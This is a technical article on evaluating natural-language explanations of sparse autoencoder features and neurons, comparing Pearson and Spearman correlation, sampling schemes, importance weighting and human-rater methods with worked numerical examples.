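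A name based on a feature's peak activations is most misleading when the feature is used to count how often a concept appears. In a million tokens, the example feature fires about 1,000 times. If its name fits only the strongest tenth of those firings, counting all of them overstates the concept's frequency tenfold. Counting only strong firings fixes this in the hypothetical example, but real features rarely have a clear threshold above which the name fits and below which it doesn't. For example, a quarter of the faintest firings of Anthropic's Arabic feature are on Arabic script.

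A count can also be too low because the feature doesn't fire on text that fits its description. The Arabic feature didn't fire on several examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a second Arabic feature fired instead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that many features don't even fire on shortened versions of their own example texts. The study excluded features that failed this check too often or were too rare. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, that removed 51% of features from SAEs with about 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million.

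It is harder to choose one weighting for an account of a circuit, meaning the steps by which features combine to produce an output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To find out which features the answer "Sacramento" depended on, they set each active feature to zero and measured the change in the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effects but ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation. Just three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

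Multiplying each activation by the sensitivity of the answer to that feature's vector did much better, with eight of the top ten features in common. An activation's effect depends on both its size and this sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and it compares different features on one prompt, not strong and weak activations of a single feature. But someone tracing a circuit has to explain whatever activations occur on the prompt, including the weak ones, which explanations usually fit less well.

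A reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar point about features built from other features. If a later feature combines the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment, a person who understands only strong bridge activations won't know what the later feature does when the bridge activation is low. The reply suggests weighting firings by their activation when judging how well a name fits (the second row of the table). This is a sensible compromise if a feature's effect is roughly proportional to its activation. For a circuit on a particular prompt, no average over all firings is enough, because the explanation has to be right at the activation levels in that circuit.

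### Stating the range an explanation covers

An explanation can also include the range of activations it covers. "Above 2.3, references to world records" is a narrower claim than "references to world records", and users can see that it leaves weaker activations unexplained.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) tries this on neurons. It computes the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activation over all the training texts about a concept, then assigns the concept a range around that mean, with an adjustable width measured in standard deviations. The method relies on each concept's activations being roughly normally distributed around a distinct mean. The Arabic feature suggests that the method will be difficult to apply to some SAE features, since Arabic text appears from the feature's weakest activations to its strongest.

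*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) instead divides a vision neuron's activations into ranges and explains each one separately. In a manual inspection of 128 units, only about 15% fired for related concepts at every range. Earlier work that looked only at the highest activations had found unrelated concepts in 31% of neurons, compared with about 85% when all ranges are included. Vision neurons therefore often need separate explanations, but these become long. Oikarinen and Weng object that five ranges can produce 15 concepts for one neuron. They prefer a list of concepts weighted by how strongly each one drives the unit, so that one short explanation can predict high activations on snow and lower ones on dogs.

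Stating a range can change how explanations compare. If an evaluator sets all activations of the example feature below 2.3 to zero and then computes the correlation on an even sample, the peak-only explanation scores 0.96 and the complete one 0.30, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 without the cut-off. The peak-only explanation should rank higher for the alarm at 2.3, and with the cut-off it does so by a wide margin. But a higher cut-off makes a good score easier to get. An explanation that covers exactly the firings above 4.6 would score 0.98 at that cut-off while describing only one firing in a hundred, so evaluators should report the share of firings inside the range along with the score.

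## Choosing the texts to score on

On an even sample of ordinary text, the peak-only explanation of the example feature scores 0.74, the complete one 0.71 and the too-broad one 0.22. Published simulation scores for rare features seldom come from an even sample, because the simulator would have to process far too much text. Researchers usually add texts on which the feature fires strongly, and some then apply weights to correct for the addition. The choice of texts can change a score greatly, and on a commonly used mix the too-broad explanation scores 0.68 instead of 0.22.

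### Why researchers add the strongest texts

Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature on 640 tokens. They would prefer random texts if the sample were large enough, but they point out that 640 random tokens probably contain no strong activations except for the most common features. The example feature fires on 1 token in 1,000, so it fires 0.64 times on average in 640 random tokens. About 53% of such samples contain no firing, which leaves the correlation undefined, and only 6% contain one of the strongest tenth of firings (those above 2.3).

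A large enough random sample is expensive. We would need 100,000 tokens, or about 1,560 texts of 64 tokens, to expect 100 firings of the example feature. According to EleutherAI, simulating five texts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 10 cents per feature in July 2024. At that rate, 1,560 texts would cost about $30 per feature, and scoring all 131,072 features of one SAE would cost roughly $4 million.

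OpenAI used the mix on neurons for a similar reason and a less obvious one. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team wanted to know whether its method would work if neurons did not combine unrelated concepts, and the texts that activate a neuron most strongly are more likely to share a single theme. Concentrating on the peaks makes sense for this purpose, but less sense for SAE features, which are supposed to separate those concepts.

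Cunningham and colleagues also rescored their features on random texts only. The scores were much lower, as OpenAI had found for neurons, although SAE features still did better than the alternatives, especially in the early layers. Cunningham and colleagues had expected low scores because a few large activations account for so much of the correlation, and a small random sample tends to miss them. For example, a sample with ten ordinary firings of the example feature has a 35% chance of including none from the strongest tenth. The peak-only explanation then predicts zero everywhere and has no correlation, compared with 0.74 on a large sample. It is therefore hard to tell whether a low random-only score comes from a poor explanation or an unlucky sample.

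Top-and-random sampling is still common. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues listed it among the popular ways to evaluate explanations, but warned against relying on it alone.

### The example feature on ten texts

Suppose we score the example feature on ten texts of 64 tokens each, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. If the top texts come from the 20 strongest out of 50,000, as in the procedure of Cunningham and colleagues, their peaks average about 6. For simplicity, we assume each top text has one peak of exactly 6.

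On the other 635 tokens, the feature fires 0.6 times on average. Half of those firings are weak (below 0.69), so we expect about 0.3 weak firings per sample. A little over half of samples contain no firing besides the five peaks. In these samples, the peak-only and complete explanations predict the same five tokens and both score 1.

The too-broad explanation scores much higher than it should. In ordinary text it covers nine silent tokens for every firing, or about 9 tokens in 1,000. In this sample it covers the five peaks and 5.7 silent tokens, so its precision rises from 0.1 to 0.47 and its score to $\sqrt{0.47} \approx 0.68$. These figures assume that the silent tokens it covers are spread evenly over all texts. If they are more common near the peaks, as other uses of "record" might be in an article about world records, the score would be lower.

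| Explanation | Even sample | Five peaks | Five peaks and one firing of 0.5 | Five peaks and five ordinary firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-only | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Complete | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Too-broad | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The last column follows from a detail in Cunningham and colleagues' procedure. They accepted a random text only if the feature's activation varied within it. This rule would change little for neurons, whose activation varies in nearly every text. But for a feature that is inactive on most texts, every "random" text now contains a firing. The sample then has five peaks and five ordinary firings with an average strength of 1. The complete explanation predicts the same value for all ten, and its score drops to about 0.80, while the peak-only explanation misses most of the ordinary firings and scores about 0.98. So adding ordinary firings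 to a sample full of peaks can lower the score of an explanation that covers them, at least if the simulator can't tell strong firings from weak ones.

Anthropic objected to top-and-random sampling in 2023. Sparse features don't fire on most random texts, so in its view the score effectively tests whether the simulator can tell a feature's large activations from zero. The example feature supports this, since the five peaks in the basic ten-text sample make up about 99% of the sum of squared activations. The weaker half of firings contributes about 0.02% on average, compared with 3% on an even sample.

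Scoring on a top-and-random sample penalizes broad explanations less when the feature is rare. On an even sample, the score falls with the number of silent tokens an explanation covers for each firing. A top-and-random sample always has five peaks, so the score depends on how many silent tokens the explanation covers in a few hundred tokens of text. If a feature fires on 1 token in 10,000 and its explanation again covers nine silent tokens per firing, we expect only 0.6 of those silent tokens in the ten texts. The score is then about 0.95, although it would still be 0.22 on an even sample. This helps to explain why OpenAI's explanation that covered every "stop" scored high, since a handful of random texts may not contain the word.

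### Two tests with corrupted labels

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the same correlation on both kinds of sample in their label tests, which allows a more systematic comparison. When the correct concept for a unit was not known in advance, they used the labels of the best-fitting concept.

The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. The extra-labels test imitates one that is too general, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs. If $m$ of the $n$ inputs contain the concept, the extra-labels test gives each of the remaining inputs a wrong label with probability $m/(n-m)$.

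The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted a success for each unit whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if it succeeded on more than 90% of units in both tests. They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including final-layer neurons, hidden neurons and linear probes (directions in the internal state trained to detect a concept). The image data came from ImageNet, Places365 and CUB200, and the language data from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also ran both tests on simulated units that match a concept perfectly, and varied how often those units were active.

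For the top-and-random version, the authors drew 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and another 25 at random.

A separate experiment used units whose function is known, such as the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. It scored every neuron with every candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. The summary measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every correct pair outranks every incorrect pair and close to 0 for random guessing. The experiment also ranked 17 metrics within each of ten combinations of model, data and label source.

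| Result for the Pearson correlation | Even sample | Top-and-random |
|---|---|---|
| Missing labels, real units | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Missing labels, simulated units | 100% | 100% |
| Extra labels, real units | 99.9% | 60.3% |
| Extra labels, simulated units | 100% | 43.6% |
| Ranking of known concepts | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Average rank among 17 metrics | 1.6 | 10.7 |

The Pearson correlation passes both tests only on the even sample. With top-and-random sampling, it narrowly misses the 90% mark on missing labels and clearly fails on extra labels. Its ranking score of 0.66 is even slightly below that of plain recall on highly active inputs, which scores 0.67. (Spearman's rank correlation fails the tests with both kinds of sample.)

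A small calculation reproduces the failure on extra labels. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of 500 inputs, a unit fires on exactly those inputs, and enough wrong labels are added that half of the positive labels in the full dataset are wrong. The 25 top inputs all contain the concept, so none of them can gain a wrong label. Each of the 25 random inputs has about a 1 in 500 chance of gaining one, which gives an average of 0.05 wrong labels per sample. About 95% of samples therefore contain no wrong labels, and the score on those samples does not change.

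Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures in their study to how rarely the units are active. Among simulated units that are active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passes the extra-labels test, and the failing metrics become less sensitive as the units become rarer. The example feature is a hundred times rarer than that 10% threshold. The test adds labels at random, whereas a real explanation that is too general includes related things, so they repeated it with real superclasses and got essentially the same results.

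They also think top-and-random sampling explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates among explanations with high simulation scores. This is plausible, since mixing top and random texts hides the errors an explanation makes when it is too broad.

The drop from 0.88 to 0.66 shows that much of the problem comes from the sample rather than the correlation. But the two versions differ in sample size as well as composition, since the even version used the labels of the full dataset and the top-and-random version used 50 inputs. Fifty random inputs would also do badly. If a concept occurs in 1 of 500 inputs, about 90% of such samples would contain no example of it. The results are good evidence against replacing a large even sample with a top-and-random one, but they don't show how to choose inputs when only 50 can be used.

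The tests also don't show how weak activations affect the score on either sample, because the labels are only on or off and the missing-labels test deletes them at random. Deleting only the labels of the weaker half of firings would raise the example feature's score on an even sample, but would usually leave it unchanged on the ten-text sample, because about 73% of ten-text samples contain no weak firing.

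### Correcting an uneven sample with weights

A third way to sample, called importance sampling, is to choose informative texts more often and then give each one less weight in the calculation. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows how to apply it to the Pearson correlation.

The method relies on writing the correlation as an average. Let $z_i$ be the true activation on input $i$ minus the mean activation, divided by the standard deviation, and let $\hat{z}_i$ be the same for the prediction. The correlation is the average of $z_i\hat{z}_i$ over all inputs. Suppose that an even sample would select input $i$ with probability $p_i$, but that we select it with probability $q_i$. If we draw $n$ inputs this way, we can estimate the even-sample correlation as

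$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\, z_i\,\hat{z}_i .$$

If we select an input ten times as often as even sampling would, we give it one tenth of the weight. The means and standard deviations in $z_i$ and $\hat{z}_i$ must use the same weights, so the evaluator estimates the means first, then the standard deviations, and finally the correlation. Every input that could affect the result must also have some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for inputs that we never draw.

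Applied to top-and-random sampling, the formula shows how far the usual mix departs from ordinary text. Suppose that each draw has an even chance of coming from the top 20 of 50,000 texts or from all 50,000. For a top text,

$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{1/50{,}000}{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0008,$$

and for any other text the weight is 2. To represent ordinary text, a top text should therefore count about 2,500 times less than another text. Top-and-random scoring counts them equally.

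With such small weights, the top texts contribute very little, and the score depends almost entirely on a small random sample. It is better to draw half of the texts from all those on which the feature fires, however strongly. For the example feature, about 6.2% of 64-token texts contain a firing. Each text with a firing gets a weight of 0.12, and each silent text again gets 2. On average, ten texts drawn this way represent 640 tokens of ordinary text with 0.64 firings, and the precision of the too-broad explanation returns to 0.1.

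As the sample grows, the scores of the three explanations therefore return to 0.74, 0.71 and 0.22. The weights remove the undeserved credit for broad explanations, but they only restore weak activations to their original 3% of the sum of squares, so the peak-only explanation still scores slightly higher than the complete one.

Weighted scores from a few texts are also very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the simulator, given the complete explanation, wrongly predicts a firing on one token of a silent text. This token has a weight of 2, while all the firings in the ten texts together weigh about 0.6, so the score drops from roughly 0.71 to 0.34. In a sense this is fair, because a rate of one mistake per 300 silent tokens would produce more than three mistakes for each real firing in ordinary text. But a single mistake could be due to chance or a fault of the simulator, and the only way to find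 out is to score more silent text.

### Anthropic's sixty short examples

Anthropic tried both an uneven sample for its small model and weights to correct for the unevenness. For each feature, Claude predicted activations on 60 examples of nine tokens each, 540 tokens in total.

| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Highest range of activation | 6 |
| Each of the other 12 ranges | 2, or 24 in total |
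| Random | 10 |
| Strongly activating tokens in other contexts | 20 |

Half of the examples thus come from across the range of activations, which answers the objection that only peaks and zeros count. However, the ranges are equally wide, like the intervals on Anthropic's feature pages, so weak firings are again underrepresented. If the example feature's strongest activation were 12, the lowest of 13 ranges would contain 60% of all firings but supply only two of the thirty examples, and about 25 of the thirty would come from the strongest tenth of firings. Without weights, the Pearson correlation on such a sample would be around 0.9 for both the peak-only and the complete explanation, and slightly higher for the peak-only one.

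The twenty examples in other contexts help catch explanations that are too broad. For a feature that fires on "the" in text about machine learning, they would contain "the" in other kinds of text. An explanation that covers every "the" would fail on them, but might make few mistakes on ten random examples. EleutherAI also considers random texts a weak test of precision. It experimented with counterexamples from features whose vectors point in similar directions, but left the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for features that fire together.

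Anthropic used the unweighted rank correlation for its main results and found that Claude explained features much better than it explained neurons. It reports that the Pearson correlation led to almost identical conclusions.

In an appendix, Anthropic corrected for the uneven sample by weighting it. Tokens from random examples received a weight of 1. The weight for examples from an activation range was the share of all tokens on which the feature fires, multiplied by the share of those firings that fall in that range. For the example feature, an example from the lowest range would get a weight of $0.001 \times 0.60 = 0.0006$.

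With these weights, the scores of many features fell close to zero, while the scores of neurons, which are active far more often, fell less. Anthropic explains that nearly all the weight lies on random examples, where the features almost never fire. A simulator can then score well by predicting zero almost everywhere, and even a low rate of false positives lowers the score sharply. Anthropic concludes that weighting favors explanations that are too restrictive.

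Part of this collapse may come from how the weights are set. A strict correction would make each weight depend on how many examples came from each group, but the rule as the appendix states it does not. The sample contains 90 random tokens, so for a feature that fires on 1 token in 1,000, the firings should have a total weight of about 0.09. Under the stated rule, the firings from all 13 ranges together weigh about 0.002. One false alarm on a random token would therefore weigh 500 times as much as all of them, compared with 11 times under correct weights, which is still a heavy penalty.

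The counterexamples also no longer serve their purpose, because they get the same tiny weight as the highest range. In EleutherAI's example, the word "stop" appears 12 times where the feature is inactive and 8 times where it fires. To represent this text correctly, the inactive occurrences should have 1.5 times the total weight of the active ones. Anyone who deliberately picks counterexamples has to estimate how common they are in ordinary text before assigning weights.

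### Estimating the correlation with human raters

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of the 2025 study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, used importance sampling on a larger scale. The researchers wanted people to judge explanations of neurons in image classifiers. Earlier studies of this kind usually showed raters only the images with the highest activations, but to calculate a correlation, the researchers needed to know which images in the whole dataset contained the concept. Labelling 50,000 images for a single explanation would have cost about $600.

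An image affects the correlation most when $z_i\hat{z}_i$ is large in absolute value, so the most efficient way to sample is to select each image in proportion to that value. The true labels are unknown in advance, so the study estimated them with SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase. It drew 80% of the sample according to these estimates and 20% evenly from all images. The even draw gives every image a chance of selection and limits the effect of a bad estimate, since no image can have a weight above 5.

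Rater mistakes were the other large source of error. The authors estimated that a rater on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, answered wrongly about 23% of the time. If only one image in a set of 1,000 contains the concept, a single rater would mark about 230 of the others by mistake. If raters' mistakes were independent, a majority vote among three would still leave about 130 false positives.

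The authors therefore replaced the vote with a probability calculated by Bayes' rule. Before anyone looks at an image, they give the concept a 5% chance of being in it, or use SigLIP's estimate. A "yes" is about 3.3 times (0.77/0.23) as likely if the concept is present as if it is absent. Three yes answers raise the probability from 5% to 66%. Two yes answers and one no raise it only to 15%, although a majority vote would have recorded a yes.

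According to *Beyond Top Activations*, its method of choosing images reduced the number needed by a factor of about 13, and its new way of combining answers reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost of the whole study by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The paper checked the method on ten ResNet-50 neurons, which had both ratings and correct ImageNet labels. Replacing all the raters with SigLIP gave an error only about 15% higher.

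The main study compared five ways of writing explanations, on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Three raters judged each explanation on 180 images. The highest average correlations were only about 0.2. The best method was Linear Explanations, from earlier work by two of the same authors, and they attribute its success to being the only method that tries to fit the whole range of activations. Two newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they work from the images that activate a neuron most strongly and produce descriptions that are too specific.

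This result is compatible with the advantage of the peak-only explanation because the units are very different. Channels in ResNet-50 affect the classifier's output even on the half of the images where they are least active, whereas the example feature is inactive on 999 tokens in 1,000. When a unit's activation varies across most inputs, an explanation of the peaks misses more of the variance.

The sampling method should also work for SAE features, because recording a feature's activations on millions of tokens takes little compute and only the simulator's predictions take a lot. When there is no low-compute way to estimate the predictions, the 2025 version of the study suggests selecting inputs roughly in proportion to the squared activation. For the example feature, about 60 of every 100 firings selected this way would come from the strongest tenth, and only about 3 from the weaker half.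 This estimates the Pearson correlation efficiently, since the correlation gives these two groups the same shares of the weight, but three firings are far too few to judge how well an explanation fits the weak activations.

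## Replacing Pearson with rank correlation

Correcting the sample does not change how heavily the Pearson correlation weights strong activations, because its formula uses squared deviations. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the activations, not their size. For a rare feature, this stops the peaks from dominating the score but also removes almost all information about strength. The score can even fall sharply if the simulator's predictions differ slightly across tokens where the feature is silent.

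### Ranks and ties

To compute the Spearman correlation, we sort the tokens by true activation and replace each activation with its rank, starting from 1 for the smallest. We do the same with the predictions, then compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. Tokens with equal values usually each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

In "Police records show she broke the world record", the feature does not activate on six of the words. These tie for positions 1 to 6, so each gets the average rank, 3.5. "Records", with an activation of 2, gets rank 7, and "record", with an activation of 10, gets rank 8. The simulator that caught only "record" had a Pearson correlation of 0.94, and the one that caught only "records" had 0.06. With Spearman correlation, the "records" simulator scores higher, at 0.54 against 0.38.

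Part of the reason is that an activation of 10 now ranks only one place above an activation of 2. The other part is that the first simulator also predicted 1 on "broke" and 2 on "world", where the feature is inactive. These small errors barely affect the Pearson correlation, but the two predictions get ranks 6 and 7 out of 8. Without these errors, the first simulator's Spearman correlation would be 0.76.

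### How ranks turn the score into an on/off test

Let $p$ again be the share of tokens on which the feature fires, and divide all ranks by the number of tokens so that they run from 0 to 1. The silent tokens fill the bottom of the order and share the rank $(1-p)/2$. The firings are spread evenly over the top, with an average rank of $1-p/2$. The two averages are exactly one half apart, whatever the activations, and the variance of the ranks is

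$$\frac{p(1-p)}{4} + \frac{p^3}{12}.$$

The first term comes from the difference between firing and not firing, and the second from differences in strength among the firings. For a rare feature, the second term is about $p^2/3$ of the total. For the example feature, with $p = 0.001$, that is about one part in three million.

The Spearman correlation therefore measures almost only whether the simulator predicts activity on the right tokens. For an on/off explanation of a rare feature, it is close to the square root of precision times recall. On an even sample, the complete explanation scores 1.00, the peak-only one 0.32 and the too-broad one 0.31. Leaving out nine firings in ten now lowers the score about as much as adding nine silent tokens for each firing.

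With Spearman correlation, an explanation's score no longer depends on which firings it leaves out. An on/off explanation that covers only the stronger half of the firings has a Pearson correlation of 0.85, and one that covers only the weaker half has 0.15, but both have a Spearman correlation of 0.71. The score doesn't depend on the spread of the activations either. The complete explanation of the lognormal feature is right about every token, and its Spearman correlation is 1.00, whereas its Pearson correlation was only 0.45.

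These properties suit counting how often a concept occurs, but not uses that depend on activation strength, such as setting an alarm at an activation of 2.3 or rebuilding the model's internal state. A simulator that predicts every activation exactly scores less than one part in a million higher than one that predicts only whether the feature is on or off, so the score gives almost no information about whether an explanation gets strength right.

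### When silent tokens do not tie

All of this depends on the simulator giving exactly the same prediction on every silent token. OpenAI's simulator rarely does, because its prediction is a probability-weighted average. If it puts 1% of its probability on an activation of 1 and the rest on 0, it predicts 0.01, and on the next token it may predict 0.007. These differences barely affect the Pearson correlation, but ranking spreads the predictions over almost the entire scale.

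Suppose that the complete explanation leads the simulator to predict 1 on every firing and tiny, randomly varying values on all the silent tokens. The predicted ranks are then spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, which gives them a variance of about 1/12. The variance of the true ranks is still about $p(1-p)/4$. In both lists, the firings are on average half the scale above the silent tokens, so the covariance is $p(1-p) \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$, and the correlation is

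$$r_S \approx \frac{p(1-p)/4}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{4}\cdot\dfrac{1}{12}}} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)} \approx \sqrt{3p}.$$

For the example feature, the score falls from 1.00 to 0.05, even though the simulator still separates every firing from every silent token. Noise on a small part of the text is enough to cause most of this drop. If the simulator gives nonzero predictions on only 1% of tokens, including all the firings, the score is 0.32, and at 10% it is 0.11.

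Predicting the strengths correctly would not help, because $\sqrt{3p}$ is practically the maximum once the predictions for silent tokens are no longer tied. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) confirm this with a general result in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, which studies pairs of variables that are often exactly zero, such as rainfall and insurance claims. They prove that a version of Spearman's measure without a correction for ties can't exceed $1 - \max(p_1^3, p_2^3)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two variables' shares of zeros. With 99.9% zeros in the true activations and none in the predictions, the limit is 0.003. Correcting for the ties in the true activations means dividing by the square root of 0.003, which gives 0.055.

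They recommend comparing a rank correlation with the range it could have reached. In *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025), the same group did this for 40,284 insurance customers in Spain, of whom 94% had made no motor claims and 91% no home claims. The correlation between the numbers of motor and home claims was 0.0031, and it could have ranged from about −0.016 to 0.17. The association is still weak, but less so than the raw number suggests.

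When there is noise on the silent tokens, dividing by the maximum changes what an explanation score measures, even though it looks like an easy fix for these scores too.

| Explanation | Pearson | Spearman, silent tokens tied | Spearman, tiny differences | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.055 | 1.00 |
| Peak-only | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Too-broad | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.054 | 0.99 |

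The too-broad explanation now scores nearly as high as the complete one. Its nine false predictions per firing are a serious error, but they affect fewer than 1% of silent tokens, and the rescaled score depends on that share. The score equals $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen firing gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen silent token, counting a tie as half. When Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels, AUC dropped for only 59% of real units.

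### The published results

Spearman correlation did worst of the metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues used to rank candidate explanations of units with known functions. It scored 0.09 on an even sample, compared with 0.88 for Pearson. They explain that most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and that these inputs largely determine the Spearman correlation.

The argument is strongest if both lists vary on the silent inputs, as they can for units in image classifiers. If a concept appears in 1 of 1,000 inputs, placing all of those inputs at the top of both lists adds only about 0.003 to the correlation. The rest of the correlation depends on how the other inputs are ordered. In a set of 50,000 images, two unrelated orderings typically have a correlation of around 0.004, positive or negative, so chance can outweigh a perfect match on the images that contain the concept.

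Spearman improved to 0.34 with top-and-random sampling. This makes sense because half of the inputs then come from the highest activations, and silent inputs no longer make up nearly the whole sample. Spearman was still far below the 0.66 that Pearson reached on the same kind of sample.

The tests on simulated units suggest that the treatment of ties contributed to these results. On an even sample, Spearman detected missing labels for 67% of simulated units and extra labels for 44%, while Pearson detected both for all of them. These units are meant to match their labels perfectly, and the labels are only on or off. If ties get average ranks, ranking a list with only two values just relabels them, so the two correlations must be identical. Some silent inputs must therefore have received different ranks, perhaps because the program broke ties arbitrarily. The paper's definition, in which ranks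 run from 1 for the smallest element to $n$ for the largest, is consistent with this. The poor results are good evidence against Spearman when silent inputs don't tie, but much weaker evidence against Spearman with average ranks for ties.

Spearman worked better for Anthropic on the features of its small model. Claude predicted activations on a whole-number scale from 0 to 9, which produces many exact zeros. Half of the 60 examples per feature also came from across the range of activation, so firings were much more common than in ordinary text. If each of those 30 examples contained one firing among its nine tokens, the feature would fire on about 6% of the sample, and differences in firing strength would account for 0.1% of the rank variance. If the feature fired on all nine tokens in each of them, as one for Arabic script might, that share would be 14%.

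Spearman on this sample still scores peak-only explanations too highly, because peaks would supply about 25 of the 30 examples for the example feature. With one firing per example, the peak-only explanation would score 0.91, compared with 0.32 on an even sample, while the complete explanation would score 1.00. Ranking removes the extra weight of strong activations but can't make up for weak firings that the sample leaves out.

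Anthropic's Pearson and Spearman scores agreed when comparing features with neurons, but that gap was so large that many metrics would probably show it. The agreement is weaker evidence that the two metrics would agree on close comparisons between two explanations of one feature.

The choice between Pearson and rank correlation can change which simulator scores higher. In 2026, Chen used GPT-4's explanations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons to compare GPT-4's original simulations with those of Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to fixed answer options. Jev had the higher Pearson correlation (0.197 against 0.160) and led on 256 of the neurons. Its average Spearman correlation was slightly lower (0.074 against 0.083), a difference just short of the usual standard of significance ($p = 0.051$). When Jev chose among four activation levels instead of ten, GPT-4's lead in rank correlation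 grew to 0.016 and became significant.

Both simulators output weighted averages, and a neuron's activation varies on nearly every token, so some of the rank correlation comes from the order of tokens on which both the neuron and the simulator are close to their minimum. Chen's averages don't separate this contribution from success on activations that matter, so we can't conclude from them that GPT-4 is better at finding weak activations.

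### Two repairs

The simplest fix is to set small predictions to zero before ranking, so that tokens that don't activate the feature tie again. A simulator that writes numbers directly may output zeros without any rounding. For example, the scoring prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) specifies numbers from 0 to 10 and includes 0.0 in its sample answer, although the study uses the Pearson correlation.

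Rounding also erases correct predictions of weak firings. Suppose the example feature's strongest activation is 12, which becomes 10 on the simulator's scale. Rounding to whole numbers then turns every activation below 0.6 into zero, including 45% of the firings. After rounding, even a simulator that predicted every activation exactly would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.74. Rounding the true activations as well would bring its score back to 1.00, but only by counting the weakest 45% of firings as silent. The complete on/off explanation would then score 0.74, because nearly half of its correct predictions of firing would count as false alarms.

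Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 on the simulator's scale would keep more of the weak firings, since rounding the predictions would then delete only 11% of them. But more silent tokens would also stay above the cut-off, because a simulator that gives a 2% chance to an activation of 10 predicts 0.2. A false prediction of 0.2 lowers the rank correlation nearly as much as a false prediction of 9.

Simulators may not be accurate enough for any cut-off to work well. EleutherAI asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, whether particular features were active on the last token of a 32-token text. It correctly rejected about 90% of inactive features. A simulator with the same false alarm rate on the example feature would wrongly predict about 100 firings for every real one, and its Spearman correlation would stay below 0.1 even if it found every firing. Requiring more confidence from Llama removed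 false alarms, but also most of the correct detections.

The second repair is to score whether the feature fires separately from how strongly it fires. The evaluator reports precision and recall for the on/off prediction, then computes the Spearman correlation only over tokens where the feature fires. Accuracy would be a poor measure of the on/off prediction, because an explanation that never predicts a firing is right on 99.9% of tokens. Silent tokens can no longer obscure differences in strength, and precision and recall show whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow.

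Scoring strength separately gives up the single number, and the strength score is misleading on its own. Among the firings, the peak-only explanation has a Spearman correlation of 0.52 because it places the strongest tenth above the rest. The complete explanation predicts the same value on every firing, so its correlation is undefined. Anthropic gave a score of zero when Claude's predictions were constant, and the same rule here would put the complete explanation far behind. Only recall, which is 1 for the complete explanation and 0.1 for the peak-only one, shows that the complete explanation covers more.

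Ranking among firings also gives small differences a lot of weight. For the example feature, about as many firings lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 2.3 and 4.6, so confusing 0.1 with 0.2 lowers the score about as much as confusing 2.3 with 4.6. If low activations are mostly noise, much of this score is noise too. The score also needs many firings to be reliable. A sample of 100,000 tokens contains about 100 firings of the example feature, and with so few, a simulator whose predictions are unrelated to activation strength will often score 0.1 or −0.1 by chance.

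Current explanations may not contain enough information about strength to stand out from that. In a separate test, EleutherAI looked only at features that were active on a given token and had the model predict each one's strength from 0 to 9. The predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.16 to 0.21 with the activation, depending on the method, but only 0.08 to 0.11 with the activation's position in that feature's own distribution, which is closer to a rank. This test pooled many features instead of comparing the firings of one, so it only roughly indicates what a firings-only score would be.

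## Scoring weak and strong activations separately

A correlation score combines all activation strengths into one number, so a low score may come from the weak firings, the strong ones or both. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by sorting the firings into bands of activation strength and scoring each band separately. The results depend on where the bands begin and end, and on the text where the feature doesn't fire. That text belongs to no band, but it is where an overly broad explanation leads to false predictions of firing. Here "peak" again means the strongest tenth of firings, and "weak" means the weaker half.

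### Equal widths or equal numbers

Anthropic divided the range between zero and a feature's strongest activation into bands of equal width. Paulo and colleagues instead sorted the firings by strength and split them into ten bands with the same number of firings in each. Quantile-stratified scoring takes equal numbers of firings from each of these ten bands.

Suppose we record 10,000 firings of the example feature, which takes about ten million tokens. The strongest will be about 9.8, so if we divide the range from zero to that maximum into ten equal bands, each will be about 0.98 wide.

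| Band | Equal width: range | Firings | Equal number: range | Firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0–0.98 | 6,240 | 0–0.11 | 1,000 |
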